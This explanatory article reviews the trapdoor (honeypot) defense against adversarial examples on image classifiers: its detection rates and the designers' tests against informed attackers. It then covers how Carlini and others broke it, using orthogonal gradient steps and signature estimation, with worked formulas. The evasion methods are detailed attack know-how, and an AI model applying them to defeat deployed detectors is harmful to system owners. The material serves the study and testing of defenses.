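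### Detection rates

All six of the attacks that Shan and colleagues used here came from static attackers, who did not know that the model contained trapdoors. Besides PGD, CW and FGSM, they ran three others:

- Elastic Net adds the sum of the absolute pixel changes to the size that CW minimises.
- BPDA was designed for defenses that make gradients unusable, and replaces the part of the model responsible with a smooth approximation.
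- SPSA estimates the gradient from the model's responses to small random changes.

In the first version's tests, standard attacks on trapdoored models produced the target label more than 90 percent of the time, about as often as on normal models. The trapdoor doesn't prevent misclassification, so the protection depends entirely on the detector.

With one defended label, the detector caught at least 93.8 percent of each attack on each dataset, at a false positive rate of 5 percent. At 2 percent it caught at least 89 percent. Shan and colleagues tested each label in turn and averaged the results, except on the face dataset, where they sampled 100 of the 1,283 labels. With every label defended, the lowest rate was 94 percent. A draft of the paper with the same minimum gives this breakdown:

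| Dataset | CW | Elastic Net | PGD | BPDA | SPSA | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.2% | 98.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GTSRB | 95.6% | 96.5% | 98.1% | 97.6% | 97.2% | 98.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 96.2% | 95.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| YouTube Face | 94.0% | 100% | 96.1% | 96.7% | 97.4% | 100% |

FGSM takes only one step, so it can't settle into a basin. The high detection rate in the FGSM column therefore suggests that the gradient at the original image already points towards the trapdoor. This is at least some evidence for a claim that the proof assumed without justification. Bryniarski and colleagues confirmed the result on the designers' own CIFAR-10 model, where FGSM cut the classifier's accuracy to 6 percent but the detector separated the attacks from benign images with an AUC of 0.994. Carlini also accepts that standard attacks on a trapdoored model produce inputs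 with the characteristics of the backdoor. Both went on to break the defense, so they had no reason to favor it.

CW has the lowest or second-lowest rate in every row, perhaps because an input that the model barely misclassifies doesn't have to fully activate the trapdoor.

The BPDA column adds less evidence than it seems to, because BPDA should behave much like PGD on a trapdoored model. Shan and colleagues call BPDA the strongest known attack, but its advantage is getting around components that block gradients, and a trapdoored model has none. They also ran both attacks with the same budget, step size and number of rounds.

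The averages over 43 or 1,283 labels may also hide weak trapdoors. An attacker who can choose among several useful labels will prefer the one with the weakest trapdoor.

The all-label results were worse in the first version of the paper, where the lowest detection rate was 77 percent and the face model did worst. Shan and colleagues traced this to crowding among the face model's 1,283 trapdoors. The average similarity between the activations of clean and trapdoored images was 0.06 when the model had one trapdoor and 0.48 when it had one for every label, which left the detector much less room to set a threshold between them. The published version uses larger photographs and a different network for the faces.

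### Comparison with other detectors

Shan and colleagues ran the same six attacks against three existing detectors. Feature squeezing simplifies the input, for example by reducing its colour depth, and flags it if the model's prediction changes too much. MagNet trains a second network to reconstruct benign images and flags inputs that network reconstructs poorly. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) measures how an input's activations are spaced relative to those of its neighbours.

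The draft gives AUCs for two of these detectors and for trapdoors, with every label defended. The table shows each detector's lowest AUC across the six attacks.

| Dataset | Feature squeezing | LID | Trapdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| GTSRB | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| YouTube Face | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.97 |

Feature squeezing did well against CW and Elastic Net, with AUCs of at least 0.91, but poorly against PGD, BPDA and FGSM on the three colour datasets. This is probably because simplifying the image removes small, finely adjusted changes but not changes that use the whole perturbation budget. Trapdoors had no comparable gap between kinds of attack.

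The published paper compares detection rates instead of AUCs and contains two mistakes. It gives an average of 90 percent for feature squeezing on traffic signs, but the individual figures average about 80. The text also says LID detected at least 72 percent of the adversarial examples from every attack, but the lowest figure in the table is 67. Both mistakes make the rival detectors look better than they were, so correcting them widens the trapdoors' lead. MagNet's results are harder to compare because its false positive rates were not set to 5 percent.

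The clearest difference appeared when Shan and colleagues raised CW's confidence setting, the margin by which the target label's score must lead. When they raised it from the default of 0 to 50, LID's detection rate fell below 2 percent on all four datasets. The trapdoor detector caught between 97 and 100 percent of attacks at settings from 0 to 100, and all of them above 80. (Three of the four CW figures for the all-label defense are below 97 percent at the default setting, so this range probably comes from models with a single trapdoor.)

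Shan and colleagues explain that an attack requiring a large lead is less likely to get stuck in a shallow dip and more likely to follow the strong shortcut the trapdoor provides. This fits the loss-landscape argument, because if natural dips are shallow and the trapdoor is deep, requiring a lower loss should push more attacks into the trapdoor.

Another explanation is possible if the detector compares the ten scores that go into the softmax function. For example, suppose the signature has a score of 20 for the defended label and roughly zero for the others. An attack that barely succeeds, with a score of 10 for the defended label and 9.9 for the original one, has a similarity of 0.71 to the signature. An attack with scores of 55 and 5 has a similarity above 0.99. The similarity rises because one score dominates, whether or not the attack used the trapdoor. Running high-confidence attacks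 on a model without trapdoors would help separate the two explanations.

### Hidden or removed?

A high detection rate against default attacks could mean that planting the trapdoor removed the model's other adversarial examples, or that they remain and the attacks didn't find them. The detection rate would be the same either way, but an attacker could get past the defense by searching differently only if those examples remain.

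Shan and colleagues suggest that planting trapdoors more heavily removes some natural adversarial examples by smoothing out the smaller dips in the loss. Any such removal would be a side effect, because neither of the two terms in the training objective raises the loss for the defended label at the many other points within the attacker's budget.

The attacks suggest that many adversarial examples still escape detection. In the designers' tests, CW attacks that took much smaller steps evaded the detector more often. Both Carlini and Bryniarski et al. searched for inputs that would fool the classifier and the detector together, and found them within the original perturbation budget of 8.

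## The designers' own tests against informed attackers

In *Using Honeypots to Catch Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks*, an earlier draft of the trapdoor paper, Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2019) tested skilled and oracle attackers as well as static ones. In some tests, the attacker removed the trapdoor or copied the model, then tried to fool the defended model with adversarial examples made on the resulting one. In others, the attacker worked directly on the defended model and tried to evade the trapdoor. The published paper keeps the removal and copying tests but replaces the evasion results with two attacks that Carlini designed.

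### Removing the trapdoor

A trapdoor is a backdoor, so tools for cleaning hostile backdoors out of a model might remove it. The attacker could then run PGD or CW on the cleaned model and submit the resulting adversarial examples to the owner's system, which still uses the trapdoored model. This works only if the examples transfer from the cleaned model to the trapdoored one.

Neuron pruning deletes neurons that seem redundant on ordinary inputs, in the hope that the backdoor depends on them. Shan and colleagues pruned single-label models for all four datasets and ran their six standard attacks on the pruned models. Accuracy on ordinary images dropped by more than 32 percent, and less than 4.67 percent of the attacks worked on the defended model. They explain that pruning had moved the boundaries between labels too far for the attacks to transfer. They don't report whether pruning removed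 the trapdoor, and it may not have, because the trapdoor's effect seems to be spread widely through the network.

Neural Cleanse, a tool that four of the same researchers published with others in 2019, looks for backdoors without being given the trigger. For each label, it computes the smallest pattern that makes the model assign that label to other images, then checks whether any label needs a much smaller pattern than the rest. If nine labels need patterns of about 100 pixels and the tenth needs only 20, the tenth probably has a backdoor. But if all ten have trapdoors and need about 20 pixels each, none stands out. The tool's designers acknowledge that it fails when more than 36.9 percent of the labels have backdoors. Shan and colleagues ran it on models with every label defended and got anomaly scores between 1.3 and 1.76, below the recommended threshold of 2.

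The designers report no such test on a model with a single trapdoor, which is the case Neural Cleanse was built for. Under the 36.9 percent rule, an owner protecting one of the 43 traffic signs would have to plant trapdoors for at least 15 others to hide the first trapdoor. Hiding the trapdoors also achieves little against a skilled attacker, who already knows that they exist. The attacker can ignore the anomaly scores and study the pattern that Neural Cleanse computed for their target label. That pattern may not match the planted one exactly, but the attacker could use it to work out which activations to avoid.

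The oracle attacker knows the trapdoor pattern from the start and can make the model unlearn it by training it further until it correctly labels images with the pattern. On single-label models, this cut the trapdoor success rate from 99 percent to about 2 percent. The detector then flagged only 7.42 percent of the attacks on the cleaned traffic sign model, hardly more than the 5 percent of benign images it flags by mistake. But very few of these attacks fooled the defended model.

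Shan and colleagues then gave the attacker the original model, trained without a trapdoor, which is the best that removing the trapdoor could achieve. Even fewer attacks transferred to the defended model. The table shows the lowest and highest success rates on that model across the six attacks.

| Dataset | Attacks made after unlearning the trapdoor | Attacks made on the original clean model |
|---|---|---|
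| GTSRB | 0.0–4.7% | 0.0–3.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0–6.7% | 0.0–2.8% |
| YouTube Face | 0.0–4.1% | 0.0–2.1% |

(The text says that the unlearning results cover all four models, but the paper gives no figures for MNIST.)

Shan and colleagues were surprised by how few attacks transferred from the clean model. They concluded that planting the trapdoor had changed the model enough to destroy transferability, and that removing the trapdoor would therefore fail no matter how well the attacker did it.

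Shan and colleagues don't report how often attacks transfer between two clean models trained separately, so the experiment lacks a control that would support this explanation. Two such models also differ, and a targeted attack transfers only if the second model assigns one particular wrong label. If only 3 percent of attacks transferred between them, the trapdoor would not be the reason.

They also don't mention adjusting the attacks to transfer better. CW's default examples barely fool the first model, so a small difference in the second can make them fail. A higher confidence setting would make them more likely to transfer. Carlini and Wagner reached a 98 percent transfer rate against an earlier detector, so low rates are not inevitable.

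### Copying the model

Shan and colleagues also tested the skilled attacker's other option, building a substitute model by querying the defended one. They used traffic sign models with one defended label, and trained the substitute on the labels the defended model gave to synthetic images.

The substitute inherited the trapdoor. For all six attacks, the detector caught more than 95 percent of the adversarial examples at a false positive rate of 5 percent. Shan and colleagues explain that the attacker has to query the model near the boundaries between labels to make examples that transfer, and that these queries can copy the trapdoor too. Presumably some of the synthetic images partly activate the trapdoor, and the substitute learns the same response from their labels. The paper doesn't report how often the adversarial examples fooled the defended model before the detector checked them, and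 the test covers only one dataset.

Relying on transfer is therefore difficult for an attacker, because attacks made on a model without the trapdoor rarely work on the defended one, and a substitute trained to imitate the defended model inherits the trapdoor.

The white-box attacker whom Shan and colleagues set out to stop doesn't face this dilemma. Such an attacker already has the defended model, so they can compute its gradients and check that it assigns the target label before submitting anything. They don't need to transfer examples from another model. The low transfer rates reflect how two models differ, and they would be just as low if the defended model had many undetected adversarial examples around every image.

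A cleaned model could still give a white-box attacker a useful starting point. The attacker could make an adversarial example on it, where the trapdoor does not influence the search, and then adjust the example in small steps until the defended model assigned the same label. The drafts and the published paper report no test of this combination.

### Allowing larger changes

In the November 2019 draft, Shan and colleagues identify another assumption behind the defense, that attackers look for the smallest change that works. An attacker who accepted larger changes might find some that look less like the trapdoor. To test this, they altered the quantity that CW minimises:

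$$\min_{z}\; \max(\|z\|_p - R,\ 0) + c \cdot \ell(y_t, F_\theta(x+z))$$

Here *z* is the change to the image, and *c* sets the weight of the loss for the target label. The attack penalises only the part of the change that exceeds *R*. At *R* = 0 this is ordinary CW, and at *R* = ∞ size no longer matters. They measured size by the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. These are some of the results for the traffic sign model with one trapdoor, at a false positive rate of 5 percent:

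| *R* | Size of the change | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 100% |
| 100 | 0.05 | 96.42% |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 91.90% |
| 10,000 | 0.31 | 91.47% |
| ∞ | 0.53 | 90.31% |

Shan and colleagues conclude that the attacker gains little, since making the changes ten times larger lowered detection by less than ten percentage points. Most of that drop came before the changes had doubled in size. As their size grew from 0.09 to 0.53, detection fell by only another 1.6 points.

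The attack was unlikely to do much better, because nothing in its formula steers the search away from the trapdoor. Shan and colleagues call it a "lower bound" attack, but it only stops penalising the size of the change and doesn't force the change to be large. Removing the penalty also leaves the search free to go deeper into the trapdoor. The paper doesn't explain why *R* is on a different scale from the reported sizes. If the units were the same, a setting of 100 would already remove the penalty for changes this small, and every row below the first would be the same.

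### Taking smaller steps

The attack that did more damage changed only one of CW's settings. Shan and colleagues tried several, including the confidence setting and the number of iterations, and found that only the learning rate made much difference. The learning rate controls how far the attack moves the image in each round. They tested four values on traffic sign models with two injection ratios. The table shows the share of attacks that escaped detection, again at a false positive rate of 5 percent:

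| Learning rate | Escaped at 10% injection | Escaped at 30% injection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.7% | 2.2% |
| 0.01 | 3.7% | 3.3% |
| 0.001 | 13.1% | 4.9% |
| 0.0001 | 19.2% | 7.7% |

At 10 percent injection, detection fell from 97.34 to 80.76 percent, so about seven times as many attacks escaped. At 30 percent injection, it fell from 97.81 to 92.32 percent. Shan and colleagues suggest that a search with small steps can settle into a natural adversarial example that larger steps would pass over.

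The designers present the 30 percent column as a remedy, on the theory that heavier planting removes the other dips. The figures only partly support this. At the smallest learning rate, 7.7 percent of attacks still escaped, more than three times the share at the largest rate. In both columns, detection was still falling at the last value they tried, so the table doesn't show how low it would go.

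Some natural adversarial examples therefore remained near the original images after the owner planted the trapdoor. The detector missed them, and a more careful search found more of them. This attacker did not need to know about the trapdoor and did not try to avoid it.

The first row also shows that the standard tests reveal little about these remaining examples. At a learning rate of 0.1, the two models' detection rates are less than half a percentage point apart, but at 0.0001, two and a half times as many attacks escape detection on one model as on the other. An owner who tested only the default attack would have no reason to prefer the better-protected model.

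Shan and colleagues point out that smaller steps require more computation. Covering the same distance at a learning rate of 0.0001 takes about a thousand times as many steps as at 0.1, and they expect the computation to become prohibitive eventually. But a white-box attacker can do this work privately before submitting an image. If each image has a 19.2 percent chance of escaping detection, the attacker needs about five attempts on average, or about 13 if the chance is 7.7 percent. An owner who blocks users after the first alarm would stop most of these attackers, provided they couldn't open another account.

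Shan and colleagues don't report how often the attack produced the target label at each learning rate, so the escape rates are less certain. With very small steps, some searches may have run out of iterations before reaching that label. If the table includes those harmless images among the undetected attacks, it overstates how well the attack evades detection.

### Avoiding the signature

The oracle attacker knows what the detector looks for and can try to avoid it. In the November 2019 draft, Shan and colleagues gave CW a third quantity to minimise:

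$$\min_{z}\; \|z\|_p + c \cdot \ell(y_t, F_\theta(x+z)) + \alpha \cdot \cos\left(h_N(x+z),\ h_N(x+\Delta_t)\right)$$

$h_N$ gives the activations of a set of neurons *N* that the attacker selects, and $\Delta_t$ is the trapdoor for the target label. The last term grows when the attack's activations resemble those of the same image with the trapdoor added, and α sets its weight. In this test the defender used neuron sampling, comparing only a random subset of neurons with the signature and choosing a new subset at run time. The attacker knew this but couldn't tell which neurons the detector would use for a given image.

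On the traffic sign model with one trapdoor, detection fell to 76.59 percent at a false positive rate of 5 percent, and the average change to the image became 6.3 times larger. Shan and colleagues concluded that even an oracle attacker has limited success and that trapdoors remain "generally robust", with detection above 75 percent even against very large changes.

Carlini summarises this claim as an AUC of 0.76 against attacks with a distortion bound 6.3 times larger, which does not quite match the draft on either figure. The draft's 76.59 percent is a detection rate at one threshold, and a detector that does this well has an AUC of at least 0.86 if its ROC curve has the usual bowed shape. The factor of 6.3 is the amount by which the changes grew during the test, not a bound on them.

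The changes were probably not very large either. In the test that allowed larger changes, ordinary CW changed images from the same model by 0.05, and 6.3 times that is about 0.32. Sizes this small make sense only if brightness runs from 0 to 1. On that scale, a PGD attack that moves every value by its full budget of 8 out of 255 makes a change of 1.74. The images that evaded the detector may therefore have changed less overall than images from a standard PGD attack, although CW can concentrate its changes, moving some pixels by more than 8 out of 255.

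The oracle's result also looks weak next to the learning-rate test. An attacker who knew nothing about the trapdoor lowered detection to 80.76 percent only by taking smaller steps. The oracle, with full knowledge of the trapdoor, lowered it only about four points further. The oracle could have used small steps too, but the drafts don't report a test that combines the two. They also don't report the value of α or how many values were tried. If α is too small, the attack does little to evade the detector, and if it is too large, the attack may never reach the target label.

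The designers' attack therefore more likely failed because its search was poor than because there were few adversarial examples left to find. Carlini, who had much more success with the same form of loss, could not explain why their attempt had failed. Neuron sampling may explain some of the difference, since he attacked a baseline version of the defense without it.

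## The first break: evading the detector while fooling the classifier

After the CCS 2020 security conference accepted the trapdoor paper, Carlini offered to test the defense with stronger attacks. Shan and colleagues gave him their code, and in September 2020 he broke the basic version, first with knowledge of the trapdoor signature and then without it. His attacks kept to the original perturbation budget of 8 and lowered the detector's AUC from at least 0.97 to below 0.02. Shan and colleagues posted a revised paper with added countermeasures on 28 September.

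### Two and a half hours

In *Realtime Screen Recording of Breaking a Defense to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini (2020) published the whole session keystroke by keystroke, with a voiceover he added a few days later. The recording runs 148 minutes and begins before he opened the code. The code came with a model that already had its trapdoors and supported only CIFAR-10, so the session tested the defense on one dataset.

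He spent about the first 20 minutes on setup, then wrote an ordinary PGD attack. By minute 44 he had confirmed that the detector caught it as well as the paper reported. Without this check, a low detection rate later might only have meant that he was running the detector incorrectly.

He began work on a stronger attack at minute 59, and 13 minutes later the AUC was down to 0.40. To confirm the result, he ran his adversarial examples through a clean copy of the designers' code. He spent the next 70 minutes improving the attack. The AUC fell to 0.25 by minute 116 and 0.017 by minute 142, partly because he let the attack run for longer.

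Carlini concluded that people greatly overestimate how hard it is to break published defenses, and that the work is often mechanical. The recording supports this for someone like Carlini, who had already broken many detectors and knew which loss function to try first. A newcomer might need much longer to reach the same attack, although it uses no unusual techniques. *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (Carlini, 2024) describes an even quicker case, in which changing one line of a defense's evaluation code reduced the model's accuracy to 0 percent.

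### A weighted sum of two goals

Carlini started with an attacker who knows the signature φ. The attacker looks for a change δ to the image *x* that achieves the following:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; L_{\mathrm{xe}}\left(f(x+\delta), y\right) - \lambda \cdot \mathrm{sim}\left(h(x+\delta), \phi\right)$$

$L_{\mathrm{xe}}$ is the usual classification loss of the model *f* for the correct label *y*, which the attacker wants to raise. The second term subtracts the cosine similarity between the image's activation vector and the signature, and the weight λ determines how much this similarity counts. (The formula describes an attacker who accepts any wrong label, though Carlini's list of requirements mentions a particular target. A targeted version would lower the loss for the target label instead.)

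He ran the attack for 100 rounds with a step size of 0.1. Shan and colleagues had used the same settings for PGD, so this attack didn't succeed by taking more or smaller steps.

The attack depended on the weight λ. Carlini found by trial and error that 5 was too small and 10 too large, and settled on 8. A made-up example shows why the range can be so narrow. Suppose an attacker can produce three altered images, and the detector flags any image with a similarity above 0.85. The last three columns give the value of the formula at each weight, with the highest in bold.

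| Image | Loss | Similarity | Result | λ = 5 | λ = 8 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.40 | Model still gives the correct label | −1.50 | −2.70 | **−3.50** |
| B | 4.1 | 0.80 | Fools the model and the detector | 0.10 | **−2.30** | −3.90 |
| C | 5.0 | 0.95 | Fools the model, but detector flags it | **0.25** | −2.60 | −4.50 |

Only image B fools both the classifier and the detector, and the formula ranks it first only at the middle weight. At a λ of 5, the search picks C, which fools the classifier by more than it needs to but is caught by the detector. At a λ of 10, it picks A, which evades the detector by a wide margin but doesn't change the label. Bryniarski and colleagues, including Carlini, later named this problem perturbation waste. The attacker can change the image only by a limited amount, and any change used to beat one test by a wide margin is unavailable for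 beating the other.

They also point out that a suitable weight λ has to work throughout the search. The gradient of the classification loss tends to be small while the model is still confident in the correct label, and it grows as that confidence falls. The same λ can therefore give the detector's term too much weight in the first rounds and too little later on, and in the worst case no single value works for the whole search.

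Even with these drawbacks, the attack reduced the AUC to 0.46. (This is the figure in Carlini's written account. The 0.40 in the recording came after he had also modified the loss slightly.)

A detector can still be useful with an AUC below 0.5. If it caught a share *s* of the attacks at a false positive rate of 5 percent, it would catch at least that share at every higher rate, so the AUC would be at least 0.95*s*. With an AUC of 0.46, *s* could therefore be as high as 48 percent. This could happen if nearly half of the attack images still triggered the trapdoor and the others were very hard to detect. Carlini reports no true positive rate for this first attack, so it's unclear how many of the images an owner would have caught.

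### Why the designers' version failed

The designers had also combined the classification loss with a penalty for similarity to the signature, and their detector still caught 76.59 percent of the attacks. Carlini calls their attempt the "exact formulation" that worked for him and says he cannot explain why it failed for them.

The two formulas do differ in how they treat the size of the change. The designers built on CW, which penalises size, so their search had to balance three quantities with two weights. Carlini set a hard limit on each pixel and needed only one weight. His attack did not penalise changes inside the limit, whereas CW gives up some similarity or some misclassification to keep the change small. The designers' changes were probably less than a fifth as large as those of a PGD attack that changes every pixel by the maximum allowed, so their search may have left most of the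 available distortion unused.

The test conditions also differed. Carlini attacked a CIFAR-10 model instead of a traffic sign model, and his detector did not use the designers' neuron sampling. The designers also don't report how they chose the weight on similarity. The useful range was narrow in Carlini's test, so a poorly chosen weight could explain much of the gap. Neither paper tests these differences separately.

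### Steps that don't undo each other

Carlini's second attack removes the weight. In each round, the attacker checks whether the model already misclassifies the altered image. If it does, the attacker takes a step that lowers the similarity to the signature; otherwise, the step raises the classification loss. The changes stay within the budget, as in PGD. The attacker therefore takes no steps to fool the classifier when it is already fooled.

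The attack can still be slow because the two kinds of step often point in nearly opposite directions. A step towards misclassification may also move the image towards the trapdoor, and the next step, away from the trapdoor, may restore the correct label. Carlini dealt with this by removing the part of each classification step that would make the image easier to detect.

Let $g_x$ be the gradient of the classification loss and $g_d$ the gradient of the similarity, each taken with respect to the pixels. The part of $g_x$ that points along $g_d$ is its projection, and subtracting it leaves

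$$g_x - \frac{g_d \cdot g_x}{\|g_d\|^2}\, g_d$$

Suppose an image has only two pixels, and $g_x$ is (3, 1) and $g_d$ is (1, 1). Their dot product is 3 + 1 = 4, and the squared length of $g_d$ is 2, so the projection of $g_x$ onto $g_d$ is 4/2 × (1, 1) = (2, 2). Subtracting this from $g_x$ leaves (1, −1), so the attacker brightens the first pixel and darkens the second by the same amount. The dot product of this step with $g_d$ is 1 − 1 = 0, so a very small step leaves the similarity unchanged. Its dot product with $g_x$ is 3 − 1 = 2, so the classification loss still rises.

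The loss rises by 1.41 per unit of distance in the new direction, compared with 3.16 along the original gradient, but the attacker doesn't have to use later rounds to undo an increase in similarity.

Carlini's paper prints a different formula, which divides by the product of the two gradients' lengths:

$$g_x - \frac{g_d \cdot g_x}{\|g_d\| \, \|g_x\|}\, g_d$$

This gives a step perpendicular to $g_d$ only when the two gradients have the same length or are already perpendicular. In the example, the lengths are √10 and √2, so the divisor is about 4.47 instead of 2, and the step is roughly (2.11, 0.11). That step still raises the similarity, at a rate of 2.21 compared with 4 for the uncorrected gradient. If $g_d$ is longer than $g_x$, the printed formula subtracts too much, and in extreme cases the step moves the image back towards its correct label.

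This is probably a misprint, because the surrounding text says the step should be orthogonal to the detection gradient. Bryniarski and colleagues give the same description, but their formula also has a mistake. Read in the usual way, it subtracts the projection of $g_d$ onto $g_x$, which in the example leaves (1.8, 0.6), a shorter step in the same direction as (3, 1). Anyone repeating the attack should follow the descriptions rather than the printed formulas.

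According to Carlini, the plain alternating attack and the orthogonal one are identical given enough rounds, and the correction only saves time. This is too strong for a neural network. Its loss has many local minima, so two searches that take different paths can end in different places. His claim that orthogonal steps never make the image more detectable holds only for very small steps that stay within budget. If the second pixel in the example had already reached its lower limit, the step (1, −1) would become (1, 0), which raises the similarity.

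With the correction, the AUC fell below 0.02, and the detector caught none of the attacks at a false positive rate of 10 percent. It would also have caught none at 5 or 1 percent, since a stricter threshold can't flag more inputs. Shan and colleagues note that Carlini's attacks used a lot of computation, for example running 10,000 rounds where a normal experiment would stop once the search had converged. They consider this reasonable for an attacker and don't count it in the defense's favor.

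An AUC close to zero means that attack images almost always look less like the trapdoor than benign images do. The owner could therefore reject inputs whose similarity is unusually low, and this reversed detector would have an AUC of about 0.98 against this attack. But the attack scores so low only because it keeps reducing the similarity for as long as the image is misclassified. An attacker who expected the reversed test could stop at a typical benign score and would have more of the budget left for fooling the classifier.

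The success of the orthogonal steps is also some evidence that the trapdoored model still has other ways to reach a wrong label. If the trapdoor were the only way, $g_x$ and $g_d$ would point in the same direction, and subtracting the projection would leave nothing. For example, if $g_x$ were (2, 2) and $g_d$ were (1, 1), the step would be (0, 0). The attack succeeded because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 channel values, and many combinations of changes to them lead to another label without making the activations resemble the signature.

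### Recovering the signature from ordinary attacks

Both attacks so far assume that the attacker knows φ, which the owner keeps secret. Carlini showed that anyone holding the model can estimate the signature:

$$\tilde{\phi} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\, h(A(x)) \,\right]$$

Here *A*(*x*) is the adversarial example that an ordinary attack makes from the image *x*. The attacker runs PGD or CW on several images, averages the activation vectors of the results, and repeats the alternating attack with this average in place of φ. A skilled attacker can do this because it requires no training data and no queries to the owner's system. If every label has its own trapdoor, the attacker aims the ordinary attacks at the label of interest.

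When the trapdoor works as the owner intends, ordinary attacks produce activations similar to φ. The attacker can therefore use these activations as samples to estimate φ, which the owner is trying to hide.

In the earlier three-neuron example, the signature was (2, 8, 2). Suppose three ordinary attacks produce the vectors (3, 9, 1), (1, 6, 3) and (4, 8, 2), whose similarities to the signature are 0.99, 0.97 and 0.98. The average of the three vectors is about (2.67, 7.67, 2), and its similarity is 0.996, higher than any of the three. Each attack differs from the signature in its own way, so averaging partly cancels the differences.

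The average is always at least as similar to φ as the least similar attack in it, because the components along φ add up in full, while the other components may cancel. So if the detector would flag all the ordinary attacks, the similarity between the attacker's estimate and the signature is at least the detection threshold.

An attacker can tolerate some error in the estimate of φ by leaving a margin. With a detection threshold of 0.85, the attack's activations must be more than about 32 degrees away from φ. An estimate whose similarity to φ is 0.996 is off by about 5 degrees, so staying more than 37 degrees from the estimate, at a similarity below 0.80, avoids detection whichever direction the error is in. If the estimate's similarity to φ were only 0.85, the attacker would need to get the similarity to the estimate below about 0.44. This is harder, but the attack with the true signature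 had already produced activations less similar to it than almost any benign image's.

The attacker doesn't know the threshold but can guess it fairly well. It has to lie above the scores of most benign images, and the attacker can estimate those scores by running ordinary photographs through the model. An owner who chose a much lower threshold would reject many honest users' images.

Carlini reports no separate AUC for this version of the attack. When Shan and colleagues tried it on MNIST models, they caught more attacks than when the attacker knew the true signature. They attributed this to errors in the attacker's estimate of the signature, which they thought an attacker could probably reduce. They agreed that both versions break the basic defense.

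A trapdoor that draws in nearly every ordinary attack gives a white-box attacker a clean sample of the signature. A weaker trapdoor would make the sample noisier, but it would also let more ordinary attacks past the detector. Resetting the trapdoor after a leak doesn't help, because an attacker with the new model can estimate the new signature in the same way.

### Two attacks with unrelated activations

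Carlini adds a more general argument. Suppose an attacker can make two adversarial examples from the same image, *x′* and *x″*, whose activation vectors are at right angles, so that *h*(*x′*) · *h*(*x″*) = 0. If the attacker submits one of them at random, he argues, the detector by definition cannot have a true positive rate above 50 percent. The idea is that no signature can closely resemble two vectors at right angles, so the detector can flag at most one of the pair.

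For a detector with a single signature, whether this is true depends on the threshold. Let *a* and *b* be the cosine similarities of the two activation vectors to φ. Because the vectors are at right angles, Pythagoras' theorem gives

$$a^2 + b^2 \le 1$$

The detector flags both examples only if *a* and *b* both exceed the threshold τ. This requires 2τ² to be less than 1, so τ must be below 1/√2, or about 0.71. Carlini's limit of 50 percent therefore holds at any higher threshold but can fail at a lower one. For example, if the two activation vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the signature is (1, 1), both similarities are about 0.71, and a detector with a threshold of 0.6 flags both.

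In the first face model that Shan and colleagues tested with a single trapdoor, clean images differed so much from trapdoored ones that an owner might be able to set τ well below 0.71 and still flag few clean ones. The threshold would have to be higher with a trapdoor for every label.

An attacker can respond to a low threshold by making more examples. If *k* examples have activation vectors at right angles to one another, the squared similarities of those vectors to φ add up to at most 1, so the detector can flag fewer than 1/τ² examples. At a threshold of 0.5, it can flag at most three. An attacker who picks at random from ten such examples would evade the detector at least 70 percent of the time.

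Finding even two may be hard, however, and Carlini doesn't report making such a pair. The difficulty depends largely on which activations the detector compares. In the digit classifier's last hidden layer, no value is negative, so two vectors are at right angles only if no neuron is active in both. But both examples have to produce the same wrong label, which normally means activating some of the same neurons. The scores fed into the softmax function can be negative, which makes such pairs easier to construct. For example, (2, 1, −1) and (2, −4, 0) are at right angles, and the first label has the highest score in both.

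Another reason the two examples need the same label is that the detector in the all-label defense compares inputs with different labels against different signatures. If *x′* and *x″* receive different labels, it may flag both at any threshold. An owner who plants several trapdoors for one label, as the revised defense allows, can likewise compare each input with several signatures, one of which might match *x′* and another *x″*.

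## The repaired defense and the second break

Before their paper went to print, Shan and colleagues added two repairs to the defense. The detector now compares only a small random sample of neurons with the signature, and each label can have several trapdoors instead of one. In their own tests on MNIST, neuron sampling cut the success rate of Carlini's attack from nearly 90 percent to 40 percent. Carlini did not analyze the repaired version and called it an open question whether a stronger attack could evade it. In 2021, he and four researchers from UC Berkeley reported an attack that evaded the trapdoor detector on CIFAR-10 every time, but it is unclear how much of the repaired defense they attacked.

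### Neuron sampling and extra trapdoors

Neuron sampling was already part of the designers' 2019 test against an oracle attacker. The owner can change the sample unpredictably with almost no extra computation. Shan and colleagues expect this to help because attacks probably avoid the trapdoor greedily, making whatever changes lower the similarity fastest. If an attack relies on a few neurons, leaving those out of the comparison could expose it.

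They expect extra trapdoors to help because several signatures cover more of the possible activation vectors than one does. An attacker who steers away from one trapdoor may run into another. They also suspect that extra trapdoors remove some of the model's natural adversarial examples.

The number of neurons limits how much adding trapdoors can help. The last hidden layer of the digit classifier has 512 neurons, so its activation vectors have 512 dimensions. Thirteen signatures, about the most that Shan and colleagues tried per label, span at most 13 of these. In principle, an attacker can make the activations less similar to every signature at once by strengthening them in the other 499.

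### The tests on MNIST

Shan and colleagues trained five models for each number of trapdoors and ran ten attacks on each model. The detector compared either all of the neurons, 10 percent of them, or 5 percent.

The oracle attacker knows every signature and searches for an adversarial example as far from them as possible. With one trapdoor per label and no neuron sampling, nearly 90 percent of these attacks fooled both the classifier and the detector. The success rate fell to 40 percent when the detector sampled 5 percent of the neurons. Extra trapdoors made little difference, because the attacker knew about all of them.

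In Carlini's other attack, which the designers call the vault attack, the attacker estimates the signature from ordinary attacks. Extra trapdoors complicate this because ordinary attacks may end up in different ones. Suppose half of them produce activations near (2, 8, 2) and half near (8, 2, 2). Their average is (5, 5, 2), a poor estimate of either signature. An image with activations of (0, 8, 2) has a similarity of only 0.73 to this average but 0.97 to (2, 8, 2), so the detector would still catch it. Shan and colleagues therefore let the attacker sort the activation vectors into clusters and estimate one signature per cluster. They also told the attacker how many trapdoors each label had.

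With both repairs in place and 5 percent of the neurons sampled, fewer than 40 percent of the vault attacks succeeded. The designers attribute some of the failures to errors in the estimated signatures.

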